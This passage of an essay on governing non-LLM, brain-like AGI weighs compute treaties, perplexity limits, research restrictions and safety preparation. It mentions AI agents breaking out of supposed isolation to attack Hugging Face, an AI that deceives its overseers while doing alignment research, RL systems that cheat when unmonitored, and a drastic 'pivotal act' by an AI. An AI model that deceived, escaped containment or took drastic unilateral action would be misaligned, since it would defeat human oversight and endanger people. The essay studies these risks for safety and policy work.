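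MIRI's draft treaty has much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Owners must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility.

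Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is twice the level at which monitoring starts, so a group that did the run without approval would break the treaty. But its ten chips would be below the limit for clusters, and no inspector would be watching them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, using fast, low-precision arithmetic. At that speed, the 16 chips would finish Byrnes's run in about two weeks. One reason the draft doesn't set a lower limit is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find 100,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

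If the middle range of the earlier forecast is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would cover about two-thirds of the cases. That is far more than California's threshold would cover, but the remaining third includes the systems Byrnes considers most likely.

Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors could train an ASI. With so many, even very rare recklessness matters. Suppose there are 20,000, and each independently has a 0.01 percent chance per year of building a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

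1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes from his cost estimate that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only slightly. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will be wasteful, it will need one of those data centres, and the same knowledge could be decisive.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model may take effect too late. Byrnes doubts that anyone will release a brain-like AGI before it becomes an ASI. He thinks its developers won't need the revenue, and their engineers will have so many easy improvements to make that preparing a product would waste time.

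Evaluators working inside a rich non-LLM company like Ineffable could learn a lot by examining a system before its release, but they would learn nothing about a group that nobody had heard of. Byrnes tentatively lists legal liability among the measures that might help a little, but it is a weak deterrent for a group with few assets.

### Measuring capability by text prediction

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use a measure called pretraining loss to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

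Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of T tokens, it is

ℓ = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^ℓ. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

A system that doesn't predict text has no perplexity score. Its developers could attach a text predictor, but the score would then measure the predictor rather than the system. Even a brain-like AGI that spoke fluently might score badly, because people are worse at guessing the next word than quite small language models are. A limit on perplexity could therefore leave out a superhuman system, even one in the world's biggest data centre, whereas a limit on computation applies to any large training run, whatever the method.

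Loss is a problematic measure even for LLMs because it describes the model before RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to the summary of Kaplan's evidence in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks companies could worsen their loss figures at almost no cost without weakening their models, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more RL. Such a limit could also push some of them towards methods that don't use text at all.

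The proposal does have an advantage over counting FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. All three could apply to a non-LLM system, but only if someone knew the system existed and could test it. A system that keeps learning might also become able to pass a test that it failed a month earlier.

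### Restricting the research itself

If neither hardware limits nor capability tests would find a small project, the remaining option is to stop people from discovering the method. Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on algorithmic improvements that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it.

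Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on hardware alone would soon become useless. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Like Byrnes, they expect other paradigms to need far less computation than deep learning, and they admit that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

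The draft is less clear about brain-like AGI. Its Article VIII mentions AI paradigms other than machine learning, but the notes list brain-inspired AI among the fields that the parties might restrict later if it seemed likely to lead to ASI. Waiting for such signs is risky if Byrnes is right that the method will look unimpressive until shortly before it reaches ASI. A companion draft, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, restricts research into paradigms beyond machine learning from the start, along with training methods designed for consumer hardware. But Byrnes considers brain-like AGI a kind of machine learning, so its developers could argue that the clause on other paradigms doesn't apply to them.

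To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* also calls for monitoring researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. Many more people can run small experiments with new learning methods, and they don't need an employer with a data centre.

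Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who "play with toy models" and post the results online that discussing it is a waste of time. He can't imagine officials treating such papers like nuclear secrets. He also recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that a court found the restrictions unconstitutional. Scher and colleagues cite US controls on cryptography as a precedent for their proposal, so the two sides draw opposite lessons from the same kind of policy. They also cite a more encouraging precedent, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. A similar agreement would be harder here, because the biologists knew which experiments they feared, and nobody can yet name the experiment that would reveal how the cortex learns.

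Publication limits would also keep information from safety researchers, who need to know how a new system learns before they can find its weaknesses. A group that already had the method could continue in secret, and fewer outsiders would be able to recognise what it was doing. Funders and conferences could discourage the most dangerous work without a law, and Scher and colleagues expect this to have some effect because most researchers want respectable careers. Such discouragement would be less effective at stopping a determined group than at slowing the field as a whole.

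### Campaigns against LLMs

Byrnes complains that public campaigns to stop AI focus on LLMs, which helps researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with a new paradigm. Such a researcher can tell campaigners that he doesn't like LLMs either and is on their side. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators too.

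One reply is that slowing the LLM companies also slows any discovery that depends on their models. Scher and colleagues warn that AI capable of doing much of AI research could find more efficient algorithms and so make limits on hardware ineffective. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to get that far, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he accepts that if they did become AGIs, they would probably go straight on to invent the next paradigm. The earlier guesses for the chance of a non-LLM system within ten years were 30 percent with agents that can do original research and 10 percent without them. If a campaign prevented agents from reaching that level, the money and talent it diverted would have to raise the chance from 10 percent back to 30 percent to cancel the benefit.

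That seems unlikely within ten years, so the complaint is a better argument for changing the campaigns' message than for ending the campaigns. They could oppose superintelligence built by any method. Byrnes has no good response to the objection he imagines campaigners raising, that people worried about AI had been giving this general warning for decades and hardly anyone listened until they could see LLMs for themselves.

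### Preparing for a system that does not exist

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into ASI. He once opened the Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, and scrolled past 20 posts before he found one that neither assumed this nor dealt with today's LLMs. If he is roughly right, less than 5 percent of the effort goes to the non-LLM route, though even the forecaster who expects continuous progress assigns it 15 percent of the risk.

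That comparison isn't enough to set a budget, because researchers may achieve less when they have no system to test. Byrnes answers that they can study brains now, and his own work on reward functions doesn't require a working AGI. If he is right about the speed of takeoff, anyone who waits for an impressive prototype will have at most two years.

Small learning systems are available too. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* made a forecast that failed, but its research suggestions don't depend on the forecast's date. One is to work out what it would mean for a model to be safe when its weights never stop changing. Another is to train such a model by interacting with it, as people raise children, instead of on a fixed collection of text. The author also wanted people to ask the companies about their safety plans, which takes almost no effort. Ineffable, AMI Labs and Oak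 Lab are obvious places to start.

Byrnes wants researchers to prepare sandbox tests, which run a system in a sealed environment, before anyone needs them. For a system that keeps learning, the procedure would have to specify how often to repeat each test. Byrnes assumes that such systems could learn at least 100 times as fast as people, so a week between tests would be like about two years of human experience. The environment also has to keep the system contained, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

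Some results from LLMs should carry over, as Greenblatt expects. Control (methods for using an AI safely without trusting it) looks the most promising, because limits on access and secure hardware don't depend on how the system learned. Tools for examining a network's internal activity could transfer, but researchers would have to work out again what the activity means. Human feedback is the most doubtful, because in LLMs it selects among behaviours that the model has already learned from people. Methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning would not work on a system that didn't write any.

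Byrnes stresses that even if one team solved the technical problem and built a safe AGI, somebody else would sooner or later build an unsafe one. He tentatively favours a "pivotal act", in which the safe AI takes some drastic step to prevent this. He considers it a bad option, but possibly less bad than the alternatives. Other people may reasonably see an AI that can take such a step as the danger they want to avoid.

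### Using AI to do the safety research

Companies hope AI will do much of the work of making later AI safe. Byrnes thinks this won't work with next-paradigm AI. An AI that doesn't share its users' goals would at best try to impress them, and people have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment. At worst it would deceive them. He also thinks that by the time such an AI could contribute to alignment research, it could much more easily invent ASI, because ASI would need only a few more improvements while alignment would still need difficult new concepts.

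Byrnes's argument about ASI being easier doesn't apply to LLMs, which can work on the problem before the new paradigm exists. He favours using LLMs but expects them to remain ordinary tools. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that LLMs can do more, at least where a computer can check the answer. Much alignment research has no such check, and METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

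OpenAI's Superalignment team, now disbanded, aimed to automate alignment research, and Scher and colleagues describe this as a key focus of a team at Anthropic. They accept that it might work if companies were far more cautious than the field is today, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGIs might not solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

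LLM agents would be most useful where they could measure a failure and try many ways of reducing it. Researchers can't yet measure the failures of a brain-like AGI, but they could build small RL systems that cheat when unmonitored, and have LLM agents search for reward functions that stop the cheating. People would still have to judge whether a solution that worked in a toy system would work in a powerful one. This work looks well worth funding as an addition to human research.

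### What should change the estimate

A forecaster who decides in advance what would count as evidence is less likely to explain it away. The 2025 forecast about small reasoners had precise conditions, but it left open whether the model could learn language from human text. A commenter on that forecast suggested an earlier test, which is whether a new design can outperform even the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with the same number of parameters, or match it with far less data. He had not seen any of the promising new designs do either.

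How much an observation should change the estimate depends on how much more likely it is in one picture of the world than in another. The earlier reader gave even odds to a picture with a simple core of intelligence, where N is 86 percent, and a sceptical picture, where N is 0.6 percent, so their average N was 43 percent. An observation three times as likely in the first picture would raise that picture's probability to 75 percent and the average N to 65 percent. One three times as likely in the sceptical picture would lower the average N to 22 percent.

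Some of the evidence will come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. That share is relevant to how soon agents might find a new method.

| Observation | L | N | Non-LLM share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system trained without human text matches LLMs on general language tasks | Little change | Up sharply | Up | Byrnes expects most of the work to come before this point, so ASI could follow within two years |
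| A new method is far more efficient than LLMs even in small experiments | Little change | Up | Up | A small group could recognise its value and develop it, and hardware limits would miss it |
| LLM agents run large projects for months unaided | Up | Up over ten years, unclear over the century | Probably down | Agents could cause a catastrophe themselves or find new methods, and Byrnes's claim that LLMs lack something essential would look weaker |
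| AI performs a rising share of AI research | Up | Up over ten years | Unclear | Both LLMs and new methods could improve faster |
| LLM progress stalls | Down | Up if money and talent move elsewhere, down if discovery needed strong agents | Usually up | LLM agents become less likely to cause a catastrophe first |
| Developers gradually absorb a new method into LLMs | Up | Down | Down | Greenblatt's smoother takeoff becomes more likely, and the combined systems mostly count as LLMs |
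| A reward function keeps small RL systems honest even when nobody is checking | Little change | Down | Down | Developers of a brain-like AGI would have something to try, though it might fail in a more capable system |
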